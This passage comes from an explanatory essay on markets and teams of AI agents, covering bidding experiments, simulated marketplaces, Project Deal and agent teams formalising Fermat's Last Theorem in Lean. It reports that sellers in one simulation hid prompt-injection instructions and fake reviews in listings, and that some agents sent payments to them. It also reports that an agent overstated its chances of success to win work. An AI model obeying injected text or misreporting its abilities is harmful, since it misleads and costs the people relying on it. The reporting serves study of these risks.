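If the winner failed, a different model made the second attempt. The operator paid all the running costs, so the setup was closer to a hierarchy that uses bids as advice than to a real market.

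| Arrangement | Tasks solved, of 50 |
|---|---|
| Market, first run | 29 |
| Market, second run | 23 |
| Market, with models' records | 28 |
| Central router choosing among the same models | 27 |
| GPT-5.2 alone, two attempts | 24 |
| GPT-5.2 alone, with better tools | 37 |

In its first run, the market beat GPT-5.2 alone by five tasks, using a third more tokens. Over both runs it averaged 26 tasks, only two more than GPT-5.2. The two market runs differed by six tasks under nominally identical conditions, so none of the differences among the first five rows means much. The three runs with a choice of models but no records averaged slightly above GPT-5.2, whether a market or a router made the choice. This fits Fradkin and Krishnan's view that variety among the models helped more than bidding.

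Tools made a much bigger difference. In the market system, a model had to submit each repair in one go, without running any tests. The same GPT-5.2 solved 13 more tasks when it could run tests and revise its work.

The operator set the value of a task, the scoring rule and the time limit, and could stop the system at any time. But the bids influenced who did the work, and Gemini got more work in the second run by overstating its chances of success. Fradkin and Krishnan give this as the main reason for that run's poor result. The operator had made the penalty larger for agents that claimed a higher chance of success, but this evidently wasn't enough to prevent the overstatement.

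### A market, an orchestrator and a lone agent

Krishnan later compared a market with an orchestrator in Strange Loop Canon's *Why Coase needs Hayek*, using 15 handwritten tasks in coding, reasoning and synthesis. The orchestrator split each task among three workers, had their answers criticised and then revised the result. In the market, three models bid, a judge checked the winner's answer, and another model could try if that answer failed. The market also tracked each model's reputation.

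| | Average score, of 10 | Total cost | Average score on reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 7.2 | $1.34 | 7.1 |
| Lone agent | 7.2 | $1.69 | 5.1 |
| Orchestrator | 6.7 | $5.33 | 5.2 |

The orchestrator cost four times as much as the market and did slightly worse. It did best on a coding task that divided neatly into validation, discounts and assembly of the result. The lone agent won two of the five coding tasks and tied another. Krishnan attributes this to most of the tasks requiring a single design that one agent could keep in mind. The market won only one coding task, and in four of its 15 coding runs no model took the job.

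The market's lead in reasoning depended heavily on one probability problem that only the market solved. If the judge scored that problem as all or nothing, it accounts for two points of the reasoning average, which is the whole lead. It would also add about 0.7 points to the market's overall score, and without those points the lone agent would have scored higher overall.

Krishnan admits that the sample is small and credits the market's success to retries by different models, not to good bids. The comparison didn't include a lone agent that also had a judge and a second attempt. The clearest result is the cost of the orchestrator, which fits the evidence of coordination overhead in Google's tests.

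### Honesty without self-knowledge

Incentive compatibility gives an agent a reason to report what it believes, but it can't make the belief accurate. Chen, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing*, prove a version of this for companies that compete to answer a query with their models. Each company reports a surplus, which is the value of a good answer times the company's chance of giving one, minus its cost. The company that reports the highest surplus wins. It receives the full value if the buyer's evaluator accepts the answer, and pays the runner-up's reported surplus either way.

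Under this rule, a company does best by reporting the surplus it expects, as long as it can't learn anything about its own chances from rivals' bids. But the group's possible loss grows in proportion to the errors in the companies' forecasts and in the buyer's evaluation. In one of the simulations, a good answer is worth 20, and the two best companies have true surpluses of 5.25 and 4.81. If the better one underestimates its chance of success by three percentage points, it honestly reports 4.65 and loses the job to the other.

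Two other studies suggest that models handle incentives better than they judge their own abilities. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) found that rules for pairing up participants worked as designed more consistently with language models than with people. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine coding contracts that each paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could do about half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their stated chances of success, but they overestimated those chances.

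Some models, including Claude Sonnet, earned more over time, mostly by accepting fewer contracts. They improved little at predicting which contracts they could complete. In a separate test on longer tasks, the Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, so asking for a new forecast halfway through may not help.

When agents are paid only for success, overconfident ones lose money, but somebody has to respond to the losses. An owner could retrain the agent, or the system could remove agents that go bankrupt, as Economy of Minds does. Paying for success also requires knowing which agent succeeded, which is difficult when several produce a result together. The theory is also harder when an agent's cost and its chance of success are both private. *Matching Tasks to Agents* (2026) finds a simple rule that maximises the buyer's profit for one task, but gives an example with two agents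 and two tasks in which no best rule exists.

### Newer models and better bids

Overconfidence persists in newer models. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested three models on command-line tasks. GLM-5.2, the strongest, overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points, and two small models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41. On one task, GLM-5.2 and a small model both forecast an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and the small model in none. If the small model were cheaper, as small models usually are, a buyer who relied on these forecasts would always choose it.

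One remedy is to correct the forecasts before using them. In *Agora*, Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026) adjusted each model's stated confidence according to how often it had been right on similar questions. On 2,000 broad exam questions, their system scored 71.9%, against 68.1% for the better of its two models alone. It gained almost nothing on scientific programming (44.4% against 44.2%), which Zhou and colleagues attribute to basing the adjustments on data from competitive programming.

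In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a small separate network instead of asking the models for forecasts. The network learned from past auctions what a turn was worth and how much to bid. As in Economy of Minds, each winner bought the work from the previous winner. In a simulated news service, agents with access to different collections of documents gathered evidence, and another agent wrote the answer.

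| News service | Questions answered correctly, % | Cost per question, cents |
|---|---|---|
| Market of small models | 73.4 | 0.102 |
| Same small model alone | 48.4 | 0.035 |
| Larger model alone | 78.8 | 1.060 |

The market came close to the larger model's accuracy at about a tenth of the cost. But it cost three times as much as the small model alone, and Gemp and colleagues didn't test the small model with three times the budget. When they used a different method to train the bidding networks, the market's score fell to 40.0%, worse than the lone agent. On questions that require chaining facts, the market scored about the same as the small model (85.0% against 84.8%) at about eight times the cost.

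Gemp and colleagues also gave up truthful bidding. In a chain of sales, a second-price auction with truthful bids charges the buyer less than its bid, but the seller needs the full bid as a signal of what its work was worth. Someone has to subsidize the difference, which reached $0.88 on a task worth $1 when a step had only one bidder. They therefore had winners pay their own bids and let the networks learn how far below their true value to bid. This works only with competition, because a lone bidder learned to offer almost nothing, and the agents before it could no longer cover their costs.

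Fradkin and Krishnan expect future systems to be hybrids, in which a central scorer weighs each bid by the agent's record. Gemp and colleagues already use a central model to rate how relevant each agent is to the question. Whoever controls these ratings has much of a planner's power over who gets the work. If the ratings predict success better than the agents do, the buyer could choose agents by their ratings alone. Bids would then be useful mainly for information the ratings leave out, such as what an agent has just read or how busy it is.

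## Agents that trade for different owners

In MarketBench, one buyer wrote the rules and paid for the computing. In a market of agents with different owners, a shopper's agent tries to get a low price, the shop's agent tries to get a high one, and each owner judges the result separately.

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect such agents to cut transaction costs dramatically (*The Coasean Singularity?*, 2025). For the price of the computing, an agent can collect quotes from hundreds of sellers, negotiate with several at once, draft a contract and keep checking that the other side honours it. If Coase was right that firms exist because these activities are expensive, companies might start to pay outsiders for much of the work they now do themselves. Obadia (2026) writes that AI is already "collapsing" these costs, in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA.

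But agents also make it cheaper to manage work inside a firm, which is why Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI may favour larger firms. Suppose a job costs $10 to manage in-house and $15 to arrange with an outside supplier. If agents cut both costs by 80%, to $2 and $3, the firm still keeps the job. The boundary between what firms make and what they buy moves only if one cost falls by a larger percentage than the other. Shahidi and colleagues expect it to shift significantly, but don't estimate by how much.

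They also expect new problems. When an agent can write a tailored job application for almost nothing, employers receive far more applications and have to work harder to find the right candidate. Sellers have more reason to hide charges when agents compare every price. Price differences between sellers largely survived the internet, although economists had predicted that it would eliminate them. One person can also use agents to pose as many buyers or sellers. Platforms may respond by charging for actions that used to be free, such as posting a message.

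Users could bring their own agent or use the platform's, called a "bowling-shoe" agent because it belongs to the platform as rented shoes belong to the bowling alley. The platform's agent would have better data and need less setup, but it might steer users towards whatever profits the platform. Platforms could also slow down or block outside agents, which would leave users little choice but to use the platform's.

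### Bargaining over harm

Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, offers a more hopeful version in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. It builds on Coase's argument that a polluter and its neighbours could settle their dispute without regulation if bargaining were cheap enough. Krier imagines everyone having an agent that knows their preferences and bargains for them all day. A delivery truck's agent, for example, would see a "clean air fee" for entering a street and either pay the residents or choose another route.

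Suppose the street has four households. The truck's fumes do 50 cents' worth of harm to each of two households, $1 to another, and $3 to a family whose child has asthma, for a total of $5. If the short cut saves the truck's owner $6, the owner can pay the residents $5.50 and everyone gains. If it saves only $4, the truck takes the detour. If talking to each household took $1 worth of somebody's time, people wouldn't make the first deal themselves, because they would spend $4 to gain $1. With agents that cost a cent per household, 96 cents of the gain remains.

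Now suppose trucks have the right to use the street, and the short cut is worth $4. The residents would have to pay at least $4 to keep the truck out. The harm to them is greater than that, but the family with the asthmatic child may have only $1 to spend. In that case the four households can raise only $3, and the truck drives through. The starting right therefore affects the truck's route as well as who pays. Krier accepts this and would leave starting rights to existing law and democratic politics.

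Residents can also overstate their harm. If the family asks for $3.90, the total is $5.90 and the truck still pays, but at $4.50 the deal fails. For a similar problem with property developers, Krier suggests a club whose members privately enter the least they would accept. Software then makes one offer for all of them. Krier argues that exaggerating wouldn't raise anyone's payment, because all members receive a common price. But if that means equal payments, each household on this street would have to get $3 to satisfy the family, and the total would be $12, twice what the short cut is worth. The family would also still have a reason to exaggerate, because its figure would set the price. Krier's other remedy is to charge people a percentage of whatever price they claim. That discourages exaggeration, but the people who suffer the most harm would pay the most.

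Krier expects good agents to become as widespread as good phones, and suggests public vouchers for people who can't afford one. A reader's comment on the blog of the Cosmos Institute, which published the essay, objects that the rich would still have better agents, and could use them to cheat the payment system or bribe whoever enforces the rules. Krier proposes to deal with cheating through automatic escrow, backed by reputations and the courts. A third party would hold the money until both sides had done what they promised. Nobody will go to court over $5.50, so small bargains would depend almost entirely on the escrow. An automatic system could work for checking whether a truck entered a street, but it's much harder to check how badly the fumes affected a child.

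### Why cheap search may not be enough

The American economist Oliver Williamson extended Coase's theory by asking which kinds of deal go wrong. He emphasised that contracts are incomplete, because nobody can foresee everything. Some investments are useful to only one partner, and some people are opportunistic, meaning they will mislead a partner or exploit a gap in the contract if they stand to gain. Together, these problems can prevent good deals.

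Suppose a supplier spends $100 adapting a machine for one customer. The output is worth $160 to that customer and $20 to anyone else. Once the supplier has spent the money, the customer finds a gap in the contract and reopens the price. If they evenly split the $140 gain from dealing with each other, the supplier gets $20 plus $70, or $90, and loses $10. A supplier that foresees this won't invest, and the two miss a possible gain of $60. A single company that owned both businesses would make the investment, because it wouldn't matter how the two divided the money.

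AI agents solve part of this problem. They make it easier to search for other customers, and if they find one willing to pay $40, the supplier breaks even. They can also write longer contracts and monitor them more closely. But they can't find a second customer if none exists, and they make renegotiation easier, which makes it easier to reopen the price.

Using an agent also creates a gap between what the owner wants and what the agent does. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare instructing an AI to writing a contract, since neither can cover every case. They also warn that owners might choose agents that are too stubborn. Suppose a painting is worth $60 to its owner and $100 to a buyer. A seller's agent that refuses anything below $90 does well against a flexible buyer, and a buyer's agent that won't pay more than $70 does well against a flexible seller. If these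 two agents meet, there is no sale and the $40 gain from trade is lost. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2026), in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, argue that a mediator should help owners design their agents, because each agent's performance depends on which agents the other owners choose.

### Microsoft's simulated marketplace

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, October 2025), by researchers mostly at Microsoft, was an early test of a market with agents on both sides. It simulated 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent searched for businesses, questioned their agents, received offers and paid. An order that met every requirement was worth twice the items' average price to the customer, and any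 other order was worth nothing. The researchers measured consumer welfare, the total value of all orders minus what customers paid.

Welfare is highest, at about 2,200 in the restaurant market, if every customer finds the cheapest business that meets all their requirements. The table gives approximate welfare when the search tool returned three or 100 businesses. Most of the figures come from the summary on the web page for Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*.

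| Customer's agent | 3 results | 100 results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 2,000 | 1,100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 |
| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 |

(The summary's text gives 1,400 for GPT-5 with 100 results, but its chart and the 44% drop in the paper both imply about 1,100.)

The best agents came close to the optimum when they were given a short list of results. Every model did worse with a long list, although an agent could have ignored all but the first three results. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw, but Gemini contacted nearly all and still did worse. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may handle long lists better.

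Comparing the market's results with the optimum is a demanding test, but it doesn't show whether the market needed agents on both sides. If every restaurant published its full menu, prices and facilities, a database search would find the best one, so conversation between agents adds value only when businesses leave something out. Bansal and colleagues did not test a shopping agent that read complete listings. Their experiment therefore shows that agents can recover missing information, but not that a market of agents works better than a website with complete listings.

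The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time and seldom choosing the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality, though in the mildest case, GPT-4.1 hiring contractors, it was 4.5-fold (60% against 13.3%). Taking the first offer does a customer no harm when the offers are equally good, but if agents do the same when later offers are better, a business gains more by answering quickly than by improving its service.

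Some businesses tried to manipulate the agents with fake awards, fake reviews or warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others used prompt injection, which means hiding fake instructions to the agent in a description. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts. GPT-4o and two small open models often sent all their payments to businesses that used prompt injection, and the two small models also fell for fake awards and reviews. In such a market, a customer's protection depends heavily on which model they use.

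### A price crash and a seller with many names

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a year of competition between agents, whereas Bansal and colleagues' market did not change over time. Five firms, each with $500 in cash and overheads of $2 a day, sold an identical product that cost them $1 per unit. About 30 customers arrived each day, compared a few firms and bought from the cheapest. The table gives the results when each customer compared three firms.

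| Model running the firms | Firms bankrupt, % | Final price, as a multiple of unit cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87 | 3.42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 67 | 3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 1.94 |

Gemini's firms undercut each other until they were selling at a loss. Most went bankrupt, and the survivor, now a monopoly, raised its price.

Karten and colleagues' first remedy was a "stabilizing firm", prompted never to sell below cost or follow rivals' price cuts. It worked well when each customer saw only one firm. When customers compared three, more than 80% of the Gemini and GPT firms failed even if three of the five firms followed these instructions. Gemini's failure rate fell to 7% only when all five did. When customers compared all five firms, over 65% failed with every model, even if every firm followed the instructions.

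The market's rules probably explain some of these failures. If every customer sees all five prices and the products are identical, the cheapest firm makes every sale and the others earn nothing, however sensibly they price. The published profit formula also includes a 5% daily tax on each firm's cash, so a firm with no sales goes bankrupt after about 51 days, instead of 250 without the tax. Real firms sell different products and can usually survive a month of poor sales. Still, the results cast doubt on the idea that easier comparison always helps customers, because more firms failed when customers compared more of them.

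The remedy, a rule against following price cuts, also costs customers money, because it keeps firms in business partly by weakening competition. If 30 customers were split equally among five firms and each bought one unit, a firm would cover its overheads at a price of about $1.33 before tax. Prices in the stable markets were higher, between $1.45 and $2.69.

In a second simulation, 12 sellers offered used cars to 12 buyers, but one dishonest owner controlled up to nine of the sellers. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. The false sellers all described poor cars as better ones, in different writing styles. A buyer who paid $30,000 for a supposedly good car received one worth $5,000. When buyers' votes pushed a false seller's reputation below 0.3, the owner replaced it with a new seller whose reputation started at 0.8.

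With three false sellers, the dishonest owner took less than 5% of all revenue. With nine, the share was only 10% to 17%, even though they made up three-quarters of the sellers. But buyers also became wary, and bids fell from about ten per round to six, so honest sellers may have lost trade too. A "skeptical guardian" prompt told buyers to compare price, description and reputation. With six false sellers, this prompt cut the false sellers' share of revenue by roughly 30%, and buyers nearly broke even instead of making large losses.

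Karten and colleagues then trained a small model for both markets. Adding it as a stabilizing firm raised the survival rate of ordinary firms from 0% to 68%. As a car buyer, it detected 92% of false sellers, up from 88% before training. It bought from honest sellers only 17% to 33% of the time, so it may have been safer partly because it bought less. It also ranked first of 20 on the researchers' own score for market health, but its training had rewarded much of what the score measures, and the other models had no such training.

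Two other simulations suggest that enforcement matters more than good intentions. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) simulates 18 agents trading under eight sets of rules. Mediation worked best, and the most effective attack on it reduced honest agents' gains by 13.3% without destroying the market. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) models a shop where deception is profitable unless buyers are likely enough to challenge it. For example, if a lie earns $3 and a successful challenge costs the liar $9, lying is profitable whenever the chance of a successful challenge is below one in three. A seller who can abandon its identity before paying the $9 has little reason to stop lying.

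### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested a market with real goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee's agent then had $100 to spend and bargained in a Slack channel without human intervention. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met to swap the goods.

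That is more than five deals per person from a few minutes of conversation, which supports the prediction about transaction costs. But Anthropic did not run a comparison in which employees traded for themselves, so nobody knows how many of the deals would have happened without the agents. The conditions were also unusually easy, with most of Williamson's problems absent. The goods were simple, nobody had to invest in a trading partner, and a seller who cheated would have had to face a colleague. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had, which shows that a short interview can leave out things the agent needs to know.

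For research, Anthropic also ran three copies of the market. In two of the four markets, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model, or the much smaller Haiku 4.5. Opus users completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, against an average price of about $20. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect.

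People didn't seem to notice the difference. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 17 preferred the results from Opus and 11 preferred those from Haiku, a split that could easily arise by chance. This is a problem for Krier, who expects competition to drive out agents that serve their users badly, because users have no reason to abandon a worse agent if they don't know they have one.

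### Copies and identities

Many market rules assume that each participant is separate and lasts for some time. Suppose a platform shares 60 hours of computing equally among six users, so that each gets ten. If one user registers as five, there are ten accounts with six hours each, and that user gets 30 hours. Selling the hours would prevent this, because five accounts have no more money than their owner. But it wouldn't protect reputations or penalties, which work only if a participant who cheats is still there later.

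People can create false accounts too, but an AI agent can represent each one fluently at almost no cost. Shahidi and colleagues discuss systems that prove a unique human is behind an account, including one that scans irises. These systems would make false identities harder to create, but they need wide adoption, and one verified person could still run a thousand agents.

Copying agents can cause problems even when everyone is honest. If a skilled agent copies itself, somebody has to decide whether the copy is a new business, whether it inherits the original's reputation, and who pays if it fails. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney and Morstatter, 2026) simulated 16 route-planning agents and 16 exact copies under three sets of rules. Under the first, the copies were new suppliers that owned their skill and kept their earnings. Under the second, they were licensed capacity, so a temporary program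 did each job and the original's owner got paid. Under the third, they were successors that shared the original's duties but not its bank balance.

Each of the 64 jobs went the same way under every set of rules, and only the ownership, duties and payments differed. Since no job failed, the simulation didn't test which rules work best when something goes wrong. It does show that watching what agents do isn't enough to tell who is responsible for it, so a market needs to settle responsibility in advance.

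### Who steers a market of agents

Each owner in these markets sets one agent's goal and can usually withdraw that agent, but nobody sets a goal for the market as a whole. In the price crash, a firm that saw the danger couldn't prevent it alone, because customers would buy from its cheaper rivals. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* draws a similar lesson from the 2010 flash crash, when automated high-speed trading systems produced a collapse that none of their designers had intended.

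Prices can also stop reflecting what people want. Hadfield and Koh note that agents' mistakes won't distort prices if each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and average out. But agents built on the same few models are likely to make many of the same mistakes. If they all favour the first offer, businesses will spend money on replying faster instead of on better food, even though no customer asked for faster replies.

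The company that runs a marketplace can do more than any owner. For instance, it could hold all offers until a deadline so that replying first brought no advantage. It can also suspend trading, as Anthropic could have done in its own Slack channel. But a commercial platform may profit from the bias toward early replies by selling faster access, and it has no power over deals that agents make elsewhere.

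## Agent teams that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

The teams of agents that Anthropic set to work on Fermat's Last Theorem belonged to one company and had a single, exact goal, unlike a market of agents with different owners. The theorem is that no positive integers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ for any *n* greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, but a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took about a year to close. The agents formalised the known proof rather than looking for a new one, which means they rewrote it so that a computer could check every step.

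### How a proof checker changes teamwork

The agents wrote in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from its axioms or from results already accepted. Mathematicians skip obvious steps and cite centuries of published work, but a Lean author must supply everything that isn't yet in Mathlib, a community library that covers a small fraction of mathematics.

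Suppose two agents are proving that the square of every odd number leaves remainder 1 when divided by 8. An odd number has the form 2*k* + 1, and its square is 4*k*(*k* + 1) + 1, so it is enough to prove that *k*(*k* + 1) is always even. One agent can prove this lemma (a smaller result used in a larger proof) while the other proves the theorem assuming it holds. Neither needs to read or trust the other's proof, because Lean checks both. Checking a contractor's work is one of Coase's costs of using a market, and here Lean does it using only some computing time.

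The agents still depend on each other's statements. If one of them wrote that *k*(*k* + 1) is always divisible by 4, the proof of the theorem would still pass, but nobody could prove the lemma, which is false for *k* = 1. A false statement therefore wastes work but can't lead to a false theorem. This also means a person who wants to know what the team proved only has to read the final statement, which for Fermat's Last Theorem is one line long.

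Everyone still has to trust the program that checks the proof. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since patched, that made Lean accept a bogus short proof of the theorem. Anthropic's proof also passed nanoda, an independent reimplementation of the part of Lean that checks proofs, so its verification doesn't depend on a single program.

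### Eleven days in August

Anthropic published the proof in September 2026, after a run from 7 to 17 August. Some earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. According to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), a project page from a Columbia University laboratory, the agents also duplicated each other's work.

The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform built by a Columbia group whose leader, Tianyi Peng, also works at Anthropic. Prove2Me keeps a shared graph that links each statement to the smaller statements that would prove it. Any agent could split a statement, and others could search the graph for unproved statements that were ready to work on. Each proof had its own file, so agents rarely interfered with each other. Each statement also had a plain-language description, which helped agents find results to reuse.

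The agents worked mostly as peers, although the statements formed a hierarchy. People wrote the one-line goal and no other mathematics, though Peng occasionally set priorities, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". The graph showed which statements were open but not which one was most worth working on next. The agents' shared plans and a few human instructions helped to settle that, as prices would in a market.

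Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* gives a timeline with excerpts from the agents' reasoning. Before working on a statement, the agents usually had others check whether it was true, which caught several false ones early. On the last day, one reviewer approved a false lemma after arguing through a case without calculating it. Another agent did the calculation and found a counterexample before any proof relied on the lemma.

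The agents sometimes badly overestimated how long work would take. On the fifth morning, their plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a major theorem, and they finished it that evening. Another step, estimated at weeks, took two hours and 16 minutes. Anthropic chose excerpts from notable moments, so these errors may not be typical, but agents bidding for work using such forecasts would have bid far too high.

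Prove2Me checks each proof separately, assuming that the smaller statements it uses are true. In principle, if the proof of A relied on B and the proof of B relied on A, both would pass, although nobody had proved either. After the run, Anthropic recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform and then built them as a single Lean project, which rules out such circular proofs.

### Why this task suits many hands

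The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon explained in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) why some large systems divide well into parts. In a nearly decomposable system, the elements within each part interact strongly but the parts affect each other only weakly, so someone working on one part can mostly ignore the details of the others.

Simon imagined two watchmakers who make watches of 1,000 pieces each and are often interrupted. One assembles each watch in one go, and the unfinished watch falls apart at every interruption. The other builds stable units of ten pieces, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. If each step has a 1% chance of interruption, the first needs about 2.3 million steps on average to finish a watch, and the second needs fewer than 1,200.

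A proved theorem is a stable unit of this kind. If an agent runs out of context or gets confused, the team loses one unfinished proof and keeps the rest. The parts also interact weakly. Excluding generated boilerplate, the August proof has about 350 lines of code per theorem, but an agent that uses a theorem needs only its statement.

Although each result in a proof rests on others, agents can prove a theorem before anyone has proved its lemmas, so they don't have to work in logical order. This helps a team because, as *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* found, sequential work limits what a team can gain. When the August team proved its last open statement, two of the deepest parts of the argument and Fermat's Last Theorem itself followed within seconds.

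Wiles and later mathematicians had already divided much of the argument into named theorems, and the agents followed a published exposition of it. A team looking for a new proof wouldn't know in advance which theorems it needed.

Keeping the parts separate also led to duplication. By Claude's own count, about a fifth of the lines in the proof files are exact copies of material elsewhere in the project, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. This is a form of coordination overhead, though an acceptable one if the only aim is a valid proof.

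Software is often harder to split into separate tasks. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line program for translating code into machine instructions, at a cost of $20,000. The program could build the Linux operating system's kernel. But the agents shared one codebase, used lock files to claim tasks, and often had to reconcile conflicting edits.

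### A thousand agents in 28.7 hours

In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reported a second formalisation, this time without Prove2Me or a researcher directing the work.

| | August run | Thousand-agent run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | dozens | 1 lead and 999 helpers |
| Model | internal model, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
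| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | about 6 billion | about 2 billion |
| Lines of code | 13 million | about 1.9 million |

This team was a hierarchy in which the lead had instructions to split the problem and assign the parts, and the helpers had instructions to expect work from the lead and ask if a task was unclear. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. The database could process simultaneous requests from 1,000 agents without mixing them up, which matters when two helpers try to claim the same task. Finished proofs went to a shared code repository, where a grader checked them.

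In earlier versions of the system, when about 100 agents shared one machine, more than half of the runs used up its memory, disk space or processing power, and Anthropic had to stop or restart them. Giving each agent its own virtual machine solved this problem.

People gave no mathematical direction during the run, although the software sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining, each encouraging it to continue. But at the start, people gave the team 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones), the definitions used in those statements, a one-sentence sketch of the proof, and 47 proved lemmas from the August formalisation.

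The second team therefore drew directly on the first result. It used only 47 lemmas, compared with 29,511 theorems, but the milestones may have helped more. They gave the team a top-level division of the argument, and Anthropic presumably had good reason to think they were true as written. The August agents had to work out much of this themselves. Martin's description of the second run as a reproduction and a "toy experiment" is fair.

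### More agents or a better model?

The thousand-agent team finished about nine times as fast because it needed a third as many tokens and produced them about three times as fast, at roughly 70 million an hour compared with 23 million.

The larger team is the most obvious explanation for the faster output, though Fable 5.2 also generates text up to 30% faster than its predecessor. Output still grew much less than the team did. If the August team had 50 members, the new team was 20 times as large, and each agent wrote on average only about 15% as many tokens per hour as before. Many helpers may have been waiting for instructions or for Lean to finish checking.

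The lower token use is harder to explain. A better model may have needed fewer attempts, but the team also had the milestones, the lemmas and different software. Because all of these changed at once, it is impossible to tell how much each contributed. Anthropic could separate them by running the newer model in a team of 50 agents with the same starting material, and then the older model in a team of 1,000.

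Neither run appears to have had a lone agent as a control, judging by Anthropic's account of the August work and the comparison between the two runs. At 100 tokens a second, one agent would need almost two years to write six billion tokens, so no member could have matched the August team in 11 days. If one agent with the same total budget (the equal-budget baseline) could eventually match the team, then the team's advantage was speed. The agent might well succeed, because it could work on one statement at a time while the graph kept track of the rest.

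Anthropic also reports that agents running on three personal subscriptions took three days to formalise Vinogradov's three primes theorem, that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. This was also done by a team, but smaller results evidently don't need dozens of agents.

Experiments that keep the model the same give better evidence on teamwork. Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *The New Science of Managing Agents*, tested GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 hard mathematics problems. Independent agents solved 35%, a team of four solved 57%, and a system that explored alternative ideas and had a team check promising answers solved 78%. The rise from eight problems to 18 is large even for a small test, although extra computing could account for some of it.

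*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) compares agents that shared a directory with the best result from independent agents. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems, a communicating team matched the best result from four times as many independent agents. In another test, four communicating agents shrank a program for recognising handwritten digits to 1,957 bytes, while the best of four independent attempts reached 3,160. Park and colleagues found that independent agents may do better when computing power is limited or there is no clear measure of progress. The Fermat teams had plenty of computing power, and every accepted proof was visible progress, so communication probably helped them too.

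The teams clearly beat the human record. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, has a five-year, £1 million grant to formalise part of a proof of the theorem. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, he wonders whether Anthropic spent more. Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives Fable 5.1's list price as $50 per million output tokens, at which the August run's output would cost about $300,000. At the $40 given in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the later run's output would cost about $80,000. These estimates leave out the text the agents read, which could add a lot.

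### Axiom and the "enormous theorem"

In late October 2026, more than seven weeks after Anthropic announced the first computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the company Axiom Math released a formalisation of a much longer proof, that of the classification of finite simple groups. The classification is a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and its original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce about 43.1 million lines of Lean.

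Axiom's people appear to have been more closely involved than Anthropic's. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues name 31 human contributors in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* and show the blueprint the agents received at the start. According to a Chinese news report, Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), the work was divided into 108 milestones and about 380 small tasks.

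The project also shows that agents can't complete a proof by formalising its published steps if one of those steps is false, however many agents share the work. Axiom found 34 places where the formal proof had to depart from the literature in a noteworthy way. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where Huxiu reports that a claim in a 1986 proof was false. The repair required a new theorem and work with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two experts on the classification. The formalisation therefore included some new mathematics, whereas Buzzard thinks the Fermat proof added essentially nothing mathematically.

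As with Fermat, Axiom clearly beat only the human baseline, since nobody had produced a complete computer-checked proof of the classification before.

### Steering towards an exact goal

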